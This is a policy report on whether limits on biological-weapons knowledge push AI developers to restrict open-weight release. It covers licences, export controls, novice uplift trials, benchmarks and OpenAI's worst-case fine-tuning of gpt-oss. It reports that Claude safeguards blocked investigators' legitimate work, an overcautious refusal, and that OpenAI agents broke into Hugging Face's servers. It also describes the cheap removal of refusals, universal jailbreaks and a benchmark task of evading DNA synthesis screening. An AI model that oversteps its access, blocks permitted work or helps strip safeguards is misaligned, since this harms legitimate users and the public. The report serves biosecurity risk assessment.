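# Whether limits on biological-weapons knowledge would lead AI developers to restrict model licences and open release

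## Open weights, licences and limits on biological-weapons knowledge

Some AI companies publish their models as files that anyone can download and run, while others keep the files and sell access over the internet. Both kinds of model now contain considerable biological knowledge. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) reports that between June and August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI disclosed that their advanced models' biological expertise frequently exceeded that of human experts. Such expertise could help someone make a biological weapon, meaning a disease-causing organism or toxin deliberately released to harm others. Developers and governments have therefore begun to limit the biological help that models may give. Whether those limits would lead developers to tighten the terms on which they publish models, or to stop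 publishing them, depends on the effects of publication and the kind of limit.

### What publishing the weights does

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training, which adjusts these numbers, is the expensive part. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with guidance from more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without repeating that spending.

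An open-weight model has published weights, so anyone can download, run and modify it. Examples include Meta's Llama 4 and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays on the servers of its developer or a partner, and users send it requests. Some developers of closed models offer only a chat application. Others let customers connect their own software, or even fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples), without releasing the weights. Downloading is the important step for biological risk because only that step puts a copy of the model outside the developer's control.

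Open-weight models are often called "open source", mostly incorrectly. Open-source software comes with its code and a legal right to use, change and redistribute it. The equivalent for an AI model would include the weights, training code, training data and documentation, on terms that allow any purpose. Most developers publish the weights and little else, so outsiders can alter the model but could not rebuild it. Experts still disagree about which components must be public, and about whether a model can be open source if its licence forbids some uses. The label has little bearing on safety, because a licence clause against weapons work might stop a model from counting as open source without changing who can run it.

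Developers cannot undo the release of open weights. A hosting site such as Hugging Face, the main public repository for models, can take a file down, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier to many casual misusers, but copies survive on private disks and other sites. A developer can fix a closed model for every user at once, but someone with an old copy of an open model may ignore the update. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) wrote in *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, that open-weight models come with "no undo button". A developer that wants to keep dangerous ability out of circulation therefore has to find it before release.

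The developer of a published model also can no longer monitor how people use every copy or enforce refusals. In September 2026 it emerged that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Anthropic banned and reported the accounts and used what it had found to strengthen its safeguards, the measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* pointed out that Anthropic could do this partly because it oversees the system Claude runs on. If the same people had run an open-weight model on their own hardware, its developer would have had no accounts to ban and probably would not have known about the misuse. A developer can still police the copy on its own servers, but malicious users have no reason to choose that copy. Microsoft and NVIDIA wrote in a joint paper,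 covered in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), that once other organisations hold the weights, the provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable".

Closed models can also be misused. Bengio and colleagues found that people who try to get around safeguards still succeed at a high rate, and thieves could in principle steal closed weights, although by December 2025 nobody had publicly confirmed a case. But a closed model gives its developer a second chance to notice misuse and respond.

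### Three meanings of "licence"

"Licence" has three meanings in this debate. A *model licence* is the set of legal terms under which a developer lets others use, change and redistribute a model. It may contain a use restriction, which forbids stated uses such as weapons development. The restriction binds people only to the extent that someone can enforce it, and it does not change the model file. Özcan and colleagues doubted that such terms have much force, citing allegations that Chinese military users had worked with Meta's models although Meta's licence prohibited it.

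An *export licence* is a government's permission to send something abroad or share it with a foreigner. The United States applied this idea to AI models on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The concern was the models' hacking ability, not biology. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it could not check each user's nationality in real time. The department exempted some trusted partners for one model on 26 June and, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026), ended the directive on 30 June. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced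 AI Models* (2026) called the legal basis novel, since the department's earlier opinions had held that remote use of software on a server is not an export. The directive took effect within days because Anthropic could switch off access to its models, which a developer cannot do once it has published a model.

The United States does not require a *release licence*, meaning government permission to publish or deploy a model. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Its text in the Federal Register rules out reading this arrangement as authority for mandatory licensing. Some politicians want to go much further. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes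 a bill that would require companies to get a permit from a new federal department to work on "advanced" AI. Anthropic has drafted a narrower bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*, it would let developers release a model unless a federal judge suspended it over an imminent risk of catastrophe, with biological weapons among the listed causes.

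Of these licences, the developer can tighten only the model licence. Governments impose export licences and release licences on developers, so those are possible causes of restricted release.

### Why the knowledge is hard to separate, and where limits can fall

A scientist who wants to make a vaccine has to understand how a pathogen infects people and how the body resists it, and a person planning an attack wants much the same knowledge. Biologists call such knowledge dual-use. Steph Guerra, a biologist who leads work on the subject at the research organisation RAND, said in RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) that AI is reshaping biotechnology "for good and for bad", and she hopes it will speed up the discovery of therapies. Bengio and colleagues cite an early demonstration in which researchers took a tool designed to make molecules less toxic and, with trivial modifications, had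 it make them more toxic.

Any limit on biological-weapons knowledge can hinder legitimate research, because a question about a pathogen seldom reveals why someone is asking. A similar problem has already occurred in computer security. CBS News reported that after AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's servers, safeguards on closed Claude models misclassified the work of Hugging Face's investigators as an attack and blocked it. The investigators turned to open-weight models. A vaccine laboratory could face the same problem.

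Developers and governments can place a limit at four points, and publication of the weights affects each of them differently.

Developers can limit what a model may answer by training it to refuse dangerous requests and by filtering its inputs and outputs. The filters run on the developer's servers and are not part of the weights. Trained refusals are part of the weights, but anyone who has the weights can remove them. The developer of an open-weight model therefore cannot promise to keep a strict rule about what the model answers.

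Data filtering limits what a model learns in the first place by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. A user who removes the model's refusals then has less dangerous knowledge to extract. This makes data filtering the limit most compatible with publishing the weights, though a determined user can try to restore the missing knowledge.

Limits on *what ability a model may have at release* restrict the result and let the developer choose the method. Before releasing the weights, the developer has to establish whether the model can give a certain degree of help.

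Finally, some limits restrict *who may use a model*. Managed access means giving a model only to people whose identity and purpose someone has checked, which rules out a public download. Access varies widely among biological design models, which learn from DNA, RNA or protein data and predict or design biological sequences. Google DeepMind restricts its protein designer AlphaProteo to selected researchers. But in one survey that Bengio and colleagues cite, 23% of the highest-performing biological tools were rated as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source.

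Restrictions on who may receive biological knowledge are older than AI models. US export rules already cover some proprietary information about producing dangerous organisms and toxins, and they treat sharing that information with a foreign national, even within the United States, as an export to that person's country. The rules exempt information that is generally available to the public, but it is unclear how that exemption applies to AI. Bloomfield and colleagues noted that a model trained only on public data can still produce combinations of information found in no single source, and that these may count as newly controlled information.

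### When a limit would change a release

Arguments about where to set a limit often use the term *uplift*, which means how much a model increases a person's ability to complete a harmful task. If a beginner could finish two steps of a ten-step task with the internet alone and five with the internet and a model, the uplift would be three steps.

A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy or a law requires extra safeguards or forbids release. For instance, a company might promise not to publish the weights of any model that could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated policies of this general type in 2025. Developers can apply the safeguards without proof that a model has reached the threshold. Several did so that year because their tests could not rule out meaningful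 help to novices.

*Marginal risk* is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models, the internet and other sources already pose. A new model that gives no more biological help than one already free to download has almost no marginal risk, even if both are dangerous. Small additions can still accumulate over many releases, which is one reason people disagree about how to calculate marginal risk.

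With these terms in hand, the causal question comes apart into conditions. A limit on biological-weapons knowledge causes a developer to restrict release only if all four of these hold:

1. The limit applies to that developer.
2. The model reaches the limit.
3. The developer has no cheaper way of meeting the limit.
4. The developer would otherwise have published the weights.

Many limits do not apply to openly released models. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued an export rule that covered the weights of certain closed models but, as *The open-weight paradox* explains, broadly excluded models whose weights are public. Developers could in effect avoid the control by publishing their weights. The Trump administration then chose not to enforce the rule. Company policies bind only the companies that adopt them, and Özcan and colleagues observed that one firm can freely publish, after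 minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Whether governments should close that gap is disputed. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter in July 2026 urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* agreed that a ban would be a terrible idea but denied that this justifies exempting open-weight models from requirements to reduce risk.

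A limit can also have no effect on release because the model falls short of it. In August 2025 OpenAI published its gpt-oss models, its first with open weights since 2019. It had first trained versions of them to be more capable of harm, to see what a malicious user might obtain, and reported that these versions did not reach its "high" capability threshold. The evidence is OpenAI's own, but if it is right, the limit required some testing and did not prevent the release of the weights.

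When a model comes near the limit, the developer will look for the least burdensome way to comply, which depends on how the limit is worded. If a rule only requires developers to forbid weapons work, they can comply by adding a paragraph to the model licence. A rule about what the model is able to do is harder to satisfy on paper. Filtering the training data may be enough, though it could also weaken the model's grasp of useful biology, and the developer can still release the weights. Developers are likely to withhold the weights only when these measures fail or are a greater burden than publication is worth.

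Many models are closed for reasons unrelated to biology. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, the leading laboratories do not publish even their older models, in part because they fear distillation, in which a competitor trains a smaller model to replicate a more sophisticated one. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and wrote that his company had never advocated a ban on them. Anthropic nonetheless keeps Claude closed, and a biological limit can hardly cause it to withhold weights it had no plan to publish. Any effect of such limits should appear among developers with a record of open release, such as Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, though even they may close a model more to protect revenue than because of biology.

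## How much biological help models give, and what changes when weights are public

A limit on biological help can change a model's release only if the model gives enough help to reach that limit. The most direct way to find out how much a model helps is to put beginners in a laboratory, let half of them use it, and compare how many in each group finish the work. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran the largest public experiment of this kind in the summer of 2025.

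### A laboratory trial with beginners

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates, to work with AI models and the internet (77 people) or with the internet alone (76). None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. For eight weeks, each participant worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for four hours a day, five days a week. The five tasks together model the production of a virus from its known genetic sequence, using a common research virus that is not known to cause disease. The researchers set the goals but did not explain how to reach them, and the supplies included irrelevant items. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

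Participants in the model group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally screen for dangerous exchanges, so the results are closer to what the models could do than to what their developers would normally allow.

The researchers registered their main measure in advance: how many people in each group completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Nine successes are too few for a precise comparison. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data fit both models greatly reducing a beginner's chances and models multiplying them by more than two and a half.

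The researchers had planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of people would finish without models and 40.4% with them, many more than did. In a companion survey, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) expected 12% to finish without models and 27% with them. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is strong evidence against the idea that a quarter of beginners with a chatbot could complete this work, but it does not rule out that models double a very small chance of success.

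Because low completion rates had weakened the planned tests, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that models multiply a beginner's success rate on a typical task by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), and that the probability of any benefit is 85.5%. This is weaker evidence than the planned comparison, because researchers who choose an analysis after seeing the data can more easily find a positive result.

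Other details of the trial suggest that models helped, though. A larger share of the model group than of the internet group reached 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. An attacker would not have to stop after eight weeks, so faster progress could matter even though models did not raise the final count.

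Active Site made some of the work easier than it would be for an attacker by supplying the laboratory and materials, simplifying some tasks, and not asking anyone to join the tasks into one continuous project. In other ways, the trial may understate the risk. Participants had four hours of training in using models, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. More skilled users might have got more help, although the heaviest users did no better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues warn against reading the result as a worst case.

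The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, helped fund the trial, and its members have an interest in a reassuring result. The Forum was consulted on parts of the design but had no authority over it, and the advance registration and blind judging left little room to bias the outcome.

### Whether hands-on skill is a barrier

Much laboratory skill is tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words and usually comes from practice. If making a weapon depends on such skill, a beginner with only a model's written help would still be far from able to make one, and limiting that help would prevent little. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argued that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier.

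Brent and McKelvey examined the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive, along with past efforts to document how to produce viruses. From these, they identified elements that make a technical project succeed and that a model can describe in words. They then questioned three models from 2024, including Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B. They reported that the models gave accurate guidance for making a live virus from DNA that anyone could buy, and concluded that models could already guide motivated users towards biological weapons.

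Accurate guidance from a model is weak evidence that a person can follow it. In Active Site's trial, 77 beginners had newer models than these, without classifiers, and 73 of them, counting those who dropped out, did not complete the central tasks. Brent and McKelvey recorded the answers models give to a well-informed questioner, but Hong and colleagues point out that a beginner may not know what to ask next or notice that an answer is wrong.

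The trial does support part of the argument. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard, because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the participants with only the internet succeeded. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People can evidently learn some supposedly tacit skills from video. The barrier is therefore weaker than many people assumed, but a model also adds less, since anyone can watch the videos without one.

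*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) presents an analysis of the participants' conversations with the models by RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation. The models frequently gave incorrect advice, so the participants' lack of hands-on skill was not the only reason they failed. Hong and colleagues had earlier noticed something similar in a task that involved choosing DNA and other supplies. People with models submitted their first requests sooner, but they asked for the right materials about as often as people without.

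This gives some reason to think that a repeat of the trial with newer models would find more benefit. A more capable model can do little about a user's poor manual skills, but it can avoid giving bad advice. The analysis's summary graphic contrasts a mid-2025 model that recommends the wrong materials and method with a 2026 model that recommends the right ones. Users would still need the skill to follow better advice. The 5.2% figure describes models that their developers have since replaced, and nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models.

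### Why a benchmark score is not uplift

Much of the evidence on models and biology comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmark results look far more alarming than the trial's results. In a post published by METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, one of the trial's researchers notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The beginners in the trial had access to the same model.

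*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could do practical work and not just answer questions. It ran eight models as agents, able to use software tools and work through a job in many steps. One task was to design DNA fragments that a commercial supplier could make, another was to write code for a laboratory robot, and a third was to get a DNA order past synthesis screening, the checks that sellers run on orders. Biologists who could also program attempted the same tasks without AI, with up to five hours for each.

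Liu and colleagues report that every model outperformed the median expert, although three models could not be compared on the screening task because they refused every attempt. Out of a possible 1, the experts averaged 0.33 for fragment design, 0.22 for the screening task and 0.20 for the robot task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had perfect scores on the robot task across ten runs. The models were weakest on the screening task, which has no published method to draw on.

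The robot code also worked outside the simulator. A human assistant loaded scripts written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high onto a real robot and passed any error messages back to the model until the code ran. All three experiments produced correctly assembled DNA.

None of this measures uplift, which requires comparing people who have the model with similar people who do not. ABC-Bench compares models with experts. Suppose a model scores 90% on a test where experts score 30%, but five in a hundred beginners complete the real work with or without the model. Its uplift for beginners on that work is then zero. The experts' scores on ABC-Bench also partly reflect programming mistakes, so a model that outscores them does not necessarily know more biology. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, adds that test questions resembling the training data can inflate a score,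 and that developers can tune a model to a benchmark without improving the ability it is meant to test.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, from February 2026, compares beginners with and without models on tasks done at a computer. The beginners with models were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than when beginners used them, so the beginners were not getting all the help the models could give. Accuracy on a computer task and success in a laboratory are different measures, so the 4.16 is not directly comparable with the laboratory figure of 1.42. Still, the contrast suggests that much of the help with computer tasks does not carry over to laboratory work.

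Automation could narrow that gap. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, found that agents can perform initial interactions with specialised biological software, which could reduce the expertise needed to use it. If agents take over the software work and robots take over the manual work, benchmark scores will predict uplift better than they did in 2025. For now, a high score is a reason to measure uplift in a trial with people, because the score alone is a poor measure of it.

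### From an answer to an attack

Even a correct and usable answer leaves most of an attack undone. In her interview with RAND, Guerra called getting information out of a model "one small step" on a long pathway. The attacker still has to obtain materials, then design, build and test the biological agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. A model's answers help mainly with planning, design, and correcting mistakes during building and testing. A model can list what a project requires but cannot supply it, and a buyer still has to get past any checks that sellers make. Guerra also asked whether a model could motivate someone to cause harm, which a trial with paid volunteers cannot answer.

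Researchers can't safely test the whole pathway, so they measure parts of it, and any estimate of the total risk depends on assumptions about the rest. Strong help with one step may change the risk little if another step stops nearly everyone, but it may change it a great deal if the attacker has the materials and practical skill and lacks only the information.

The value of withholding information also depends on who wants it. In August, RAND (2026) announced a report on layered defences and contrasted lone individuals with well-funded groups and state programmes. Cutting off information or materials may stop an individual with few resources, but a state can work around the barrier and is more likely to be deterred by the cost of an attack or the chance of getting caught. The biological case for restricting open models therefore rests mostly on the risk from individuals and small groups.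 The beginners in Active Site's trial most resemble these people, though a trained biologist acting alone would start from a much better position.

### What changes when the weights are public

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses control of the model, but publication does not make the model's biological answers more accurate. How much the loss of control matters therefore depends first on whether published models are good at biology, and the best of them appear to be.

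Guerra's team tested a few open-weight models and found their capabilities "quite comparable" to those of the most advanced models, but she gave no scores in her interview with RAND. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, evaluated GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI found the model a few months behind two leading closed models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on hacking and biology tasks.

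The models differ much more in what they refuse. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* covers a wider range of models. The most cautious refused almost every dangerous biological question, and the best open-weight model refused fewer than half.

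*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports slightly milder results. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions much more often than the American models CAISI tested, but less often than the other Chinese ones. CAISI saw some refusals where SaferAI saw none, possibly because the two asked for different things. In CAISI's hacking tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions but never refused to develop an attack when the request did not sound malicious.

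Refusal rates are an imperfect guide to danger. CAISI scored the biological answers for willingness and detail but did not check whether they were right, so a long, useless answer could score as high as a correct one. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a test in which a model's refusals poorly predicted how risky its protein designs were. Openness alone does not explain the gap in refusal rates. On ABC-Bench, Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rarely refused, and so did the open-weight models Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5.

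Guerra's team found that users can often remove refusals from published weights cheaply, and *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), also notes this. CAISI tried only rewording requests, so it treats its refusal results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2.

How much risk publishing a model's weights adds depends on how well its safeguards work while the weights are closed. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 89.6% of the beginners with models did not indicate any difficulty getting past the safeguards. Some may have had trouble without mentioning it, but the figure hardly suggests a serious obstacle. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's refusals across many requests, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and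 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Publishing the weights of a model with such weak safeguards removes less protection than publishing those of a model that refuses reliably, but the developer still loses the chance to fix the weakness.

A malicious user could also try to train a released model further to add abilities it lacked at release. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025) reports how the company tested gpt-oss for this.

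Active Site's trial is also a rough guide to how much help beginners might get from published weights of similar ability, because its models ran without classifiers, much as a downloaded model does on a private machine. By CAISI's measurements, GLM-5.2 is about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, months after the trial ended. CAISI tested biology only as part of broader science benchmarks and did not score it separately. If GLM-5.2's ability in biology is in line with its overall ability, anyone can now download a model at least as helpful as those in the trial, and withholding another model of that standard would do little to limit access to such help.

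A limit could make more difference for models well beyond that standard. Nobody has run a laboratory trial of those models with beginners, and developers' own evidence is often thin. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026 against four evaluation approaches designed for public weights. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

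## How developers test whether weights are safe to release

A developer cannot recall published weights, so before release it has to judge what other people could turn them into. Google and Meta had reported how often their open models, Gemma and Llama 3, refused unsafe requests. When OpenAI prepared to release gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers pointed out that this evidence was flawed because it described the models as released, and a determined attacker would modify a model first.

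### From a test score to a decision

A developer first has to measure what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. On one set of long questions about creating biological threats, the released version of OpenAI's gpt-oss scored about zero because it always refused. A version that OpenAI had trained to comply and to do better at biology beat the human expert baseline of about 20%.

The developer then compares the result with its capability threshold. Most thresholds concern uplift, which benchmarks do not measure, so developers use benchmarks as a screen. A low score can clear a model without further testing. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, testers begin with evaluations designed to detect any sign of risk. If the model scores well on them, the testers move on to uplift studies or to red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model.

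If the model reaches the threshold, the decision depends on which safeguards will still work after release. Filters and account bans work only on a closed service, and a model's refusals are weak protection once its weights are published. OpenAI found that some further training brought refusals of unsafe prompts close to 0%, and that the model could keep its performance on general benchmarks.

The same threshold can therefore permit a closed release and rule out an open one. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a closed system that browses the web and carries out tasks, as "High" in biological capability. OpenAI's policy allows it to release a High system to the public if the safeguards against misuse are strong enough. If gpt-oss had been equally capable, OpenAI could not have kept such safeguards running on other people's copies.

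Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that an open model should count as crossing a threshold at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because more people can modify the open model and nobody can supervise all of its uses. Their paper, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, is a joint work of the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai.

A developer could apply this idea either by testing the model as released against a lower threshold, or by keeping the threshold and testing a version it has deliberately made more dangerous. Doing both counts some of the same danger twice. A little extra margin still makes sense, because the tests may not have revealed everything the model can do and the developer cannot recall the weights after release.

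### Where developers set the threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of model capability, High and Critical. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability could open unprecedented new ones. In biology, a High model gives "meaningful counterfactual uplift to novice actors" that lets them create known biological threats. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the novices could have done without the model.

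A High rating in biology triggers security controls and, if OpenAI offers the model to outsiders, safeguards against misuse. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capability. OpenAI was still using both levels in August 2026, when it said it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in a new model.

OpenAI applies the same threshold to open-weight models as to its other models, but changes the test. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) repeats the company's earlier position that testing should cover the ways "a malicious party could feasibly modify the model", including fine-tuning.

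Meta starts from the outcomes it wants to prevent. Its framework lists three for chemical and biological weapons:

- **CB 1:** known medium-impact weapons come within reach of people with low or moderate skill.
- **CB 2:** highly skilled people gain high-impact weapons equivalent to known agents.
- **CB 3:** highly skilled people develop high-impact biological weapons with novel capabilities.

Meta rates a model "high" if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to a scenario that leads to one of these outcomes. Meta may then deploy the model only if safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". A model is "critical" if continuing to develop it could contribute to such a scenario, or if its release would uniquely enable one and Meta cannot reduce the risk.

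Models with similar benchmark scores could fall on different sides of these thresholds, depending on which users the testers had in mind. A model that gives novices little help but saves a trained team months of work might fall below OpenAI's High level and still reach Meta's.

Meta applies the same standards to open and closed releases but tests the models differently. If it is considering releasing a model's weights or letting customers fine-tune it, Meta first trains the model in the dangerous subject to estimate the upper limit of its ability. Meta also has to consider attackers who can train the model further.

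Meta gives an example of the refusals it would expect from a model above the moderate level. On BioTIER, SecureBio's test of biological safeguards, the model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when testers use known methods of attack. That is a lenient standard even for a closed model, since it could give unsafe answers to 60% of requests under attack and still pass. An open model would struggle to meet even this standard if fine-tuning counted as an attack. Meta's conditions therefore come close to requiring that a high-rated model stay closed, though Meta does not state this.

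Anthropic also uses two thresholds. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel weapons. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed CB-2. Anthropic publishes no weights, so it uses these thresholds to decide how to protect a closed service.

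Such judgements are getting harder to make. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, reports that Anthropic could not confidently rule out that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic warned that existing methods might soon be unable to give a clear answer about the next threshold. A company that cannot rule out such a risk can add safeguards to a closed model as a precaution, but the equivalent precaution for an open model is to withhold the weights.

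Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in September 2025, refers to attackers' resources, whereas OpenAI refers to novices. A model reaches the framework's first level for these weapons if it helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning test is the fullest public example of a developer applying its threshold to open weights. In the test, OpenAI deliberately made gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open models, more dangerous.

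OpenAI first described the attacker as a person or group with technical expertise, strong computing infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget that could reach seven figures in US dollars. The attacker cannot build a comparable model from scratch but can do a great deal of further training on someone else's. OpenAI then simulated this attacker using its own best training methods.

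The researchers first trained a near-final version of the model to stop refusing. They then trained it on biological material and on using a web browser, because their earlier work had found that browsing substantially improves results on biological risk tests. They also trained it to find mistakes in laboratory protocols, the skill in which it lagged furthest behind experts. OpenAI never released the resulting model.

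The table gives the expert scores on the main biological tests and how the fine-tuned model compared.

| Test | What it measures | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form threat questions | Accuracy of detailed answers about creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Multiple-choice questions on knowledge that comes from practice or contacts in the field | 63% for a strong individual expert; 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two |
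| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published protocols | 42% (median) | Below the experts |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in unpublished protocols written by scientists | 36.4% for a strong individual expert | Below the experts |
| Virology troubleshooting | Solving problems in virology experiments | 40% (average) | Above the experts |

The model was better at answering questions than at working out why an experiment had failed. OpenAI also noted that gpt-oss handles only text, which limits its use for laboratory problems that require visual inspection.

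To judge whether these scores reached the High threshold, OpenAI compared the fine-tuned model with o3, its leading closed reasoning model at the time, which it had already judged to be below High. It used a version of o3 without refusals so that both models would try to answer. On OpenAI's own biological tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on tacit knowledge and did worse on everything else. In the model card's results, which are for the release version of gpt-oss, o3 was slightly ahead on tacit knowledge as well. Both tacit knowledge differences are about a point, which is too small to matter.

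SecureBio ran its own tests and found the fine-tuned model similar to o3 on average across four benchmarks. It also tried longer design tasks and manual red-teaming, and concluded overall that gpt-oss was less reliable and showed less depth than o3. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and decided that gpt-oss did not reach High capability even after the hostile training.

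OpenAI then tested whether the release would give attackers something they could not already download. Its fine-tuned model was generally the most capable of the open models OpenAI tested, though often by a small margin. It matched the Chinese model Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge, slightly beat DeepSeek R1-0528 on ProtocolQA, and was statistically indistinguishable from R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking on the long-form questions. It was clearly better than all three only on TroubleshootingBench.

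This comparison made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to the other models, because OpenAI had not given them the same hostile training. An attacker could presumably have improved them too. OpenAI also compared the ordinary gpt-oss, without browsing, and found that another open model already scored at or near the same level on most tests. It concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance what open models could do. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

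Outside reviewers had some influence on the test but could not block the release. METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang read an early draft, received unpublished details of the training data and methods, and had an hour to question the researchers. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. In response, OpenAI made the test harder by adding training data on protocol errors and a new benchmark.

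### Whether the reasoning still holds

OpenAI's argument about the threshold was that o3 was below High and that the most dangerous version of gpt-oss OpenAI could make was no more capable than o3. Active Site's laboratory trial, in which beginners could use o3 without its usual filters, has since provided some support for the first claim. The trial was small, but its results don't suggest that OpenAI had badly underestimated o3.

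The second part depends on how hard OpenAI tried to make the model dangerous. It tried several ways of getting more from the model, and having many copies vote on each answer brought no improvement. But it acknowledged that it had used fairly little training data and simple tools, and had not restored the dangerous documents it had filtered out of the original training data. An attacker might also find a better method years later, when the weights would still be available. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the research institute Mila, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Zhang quotes him in arguing that developers should define the attacker more carefully.

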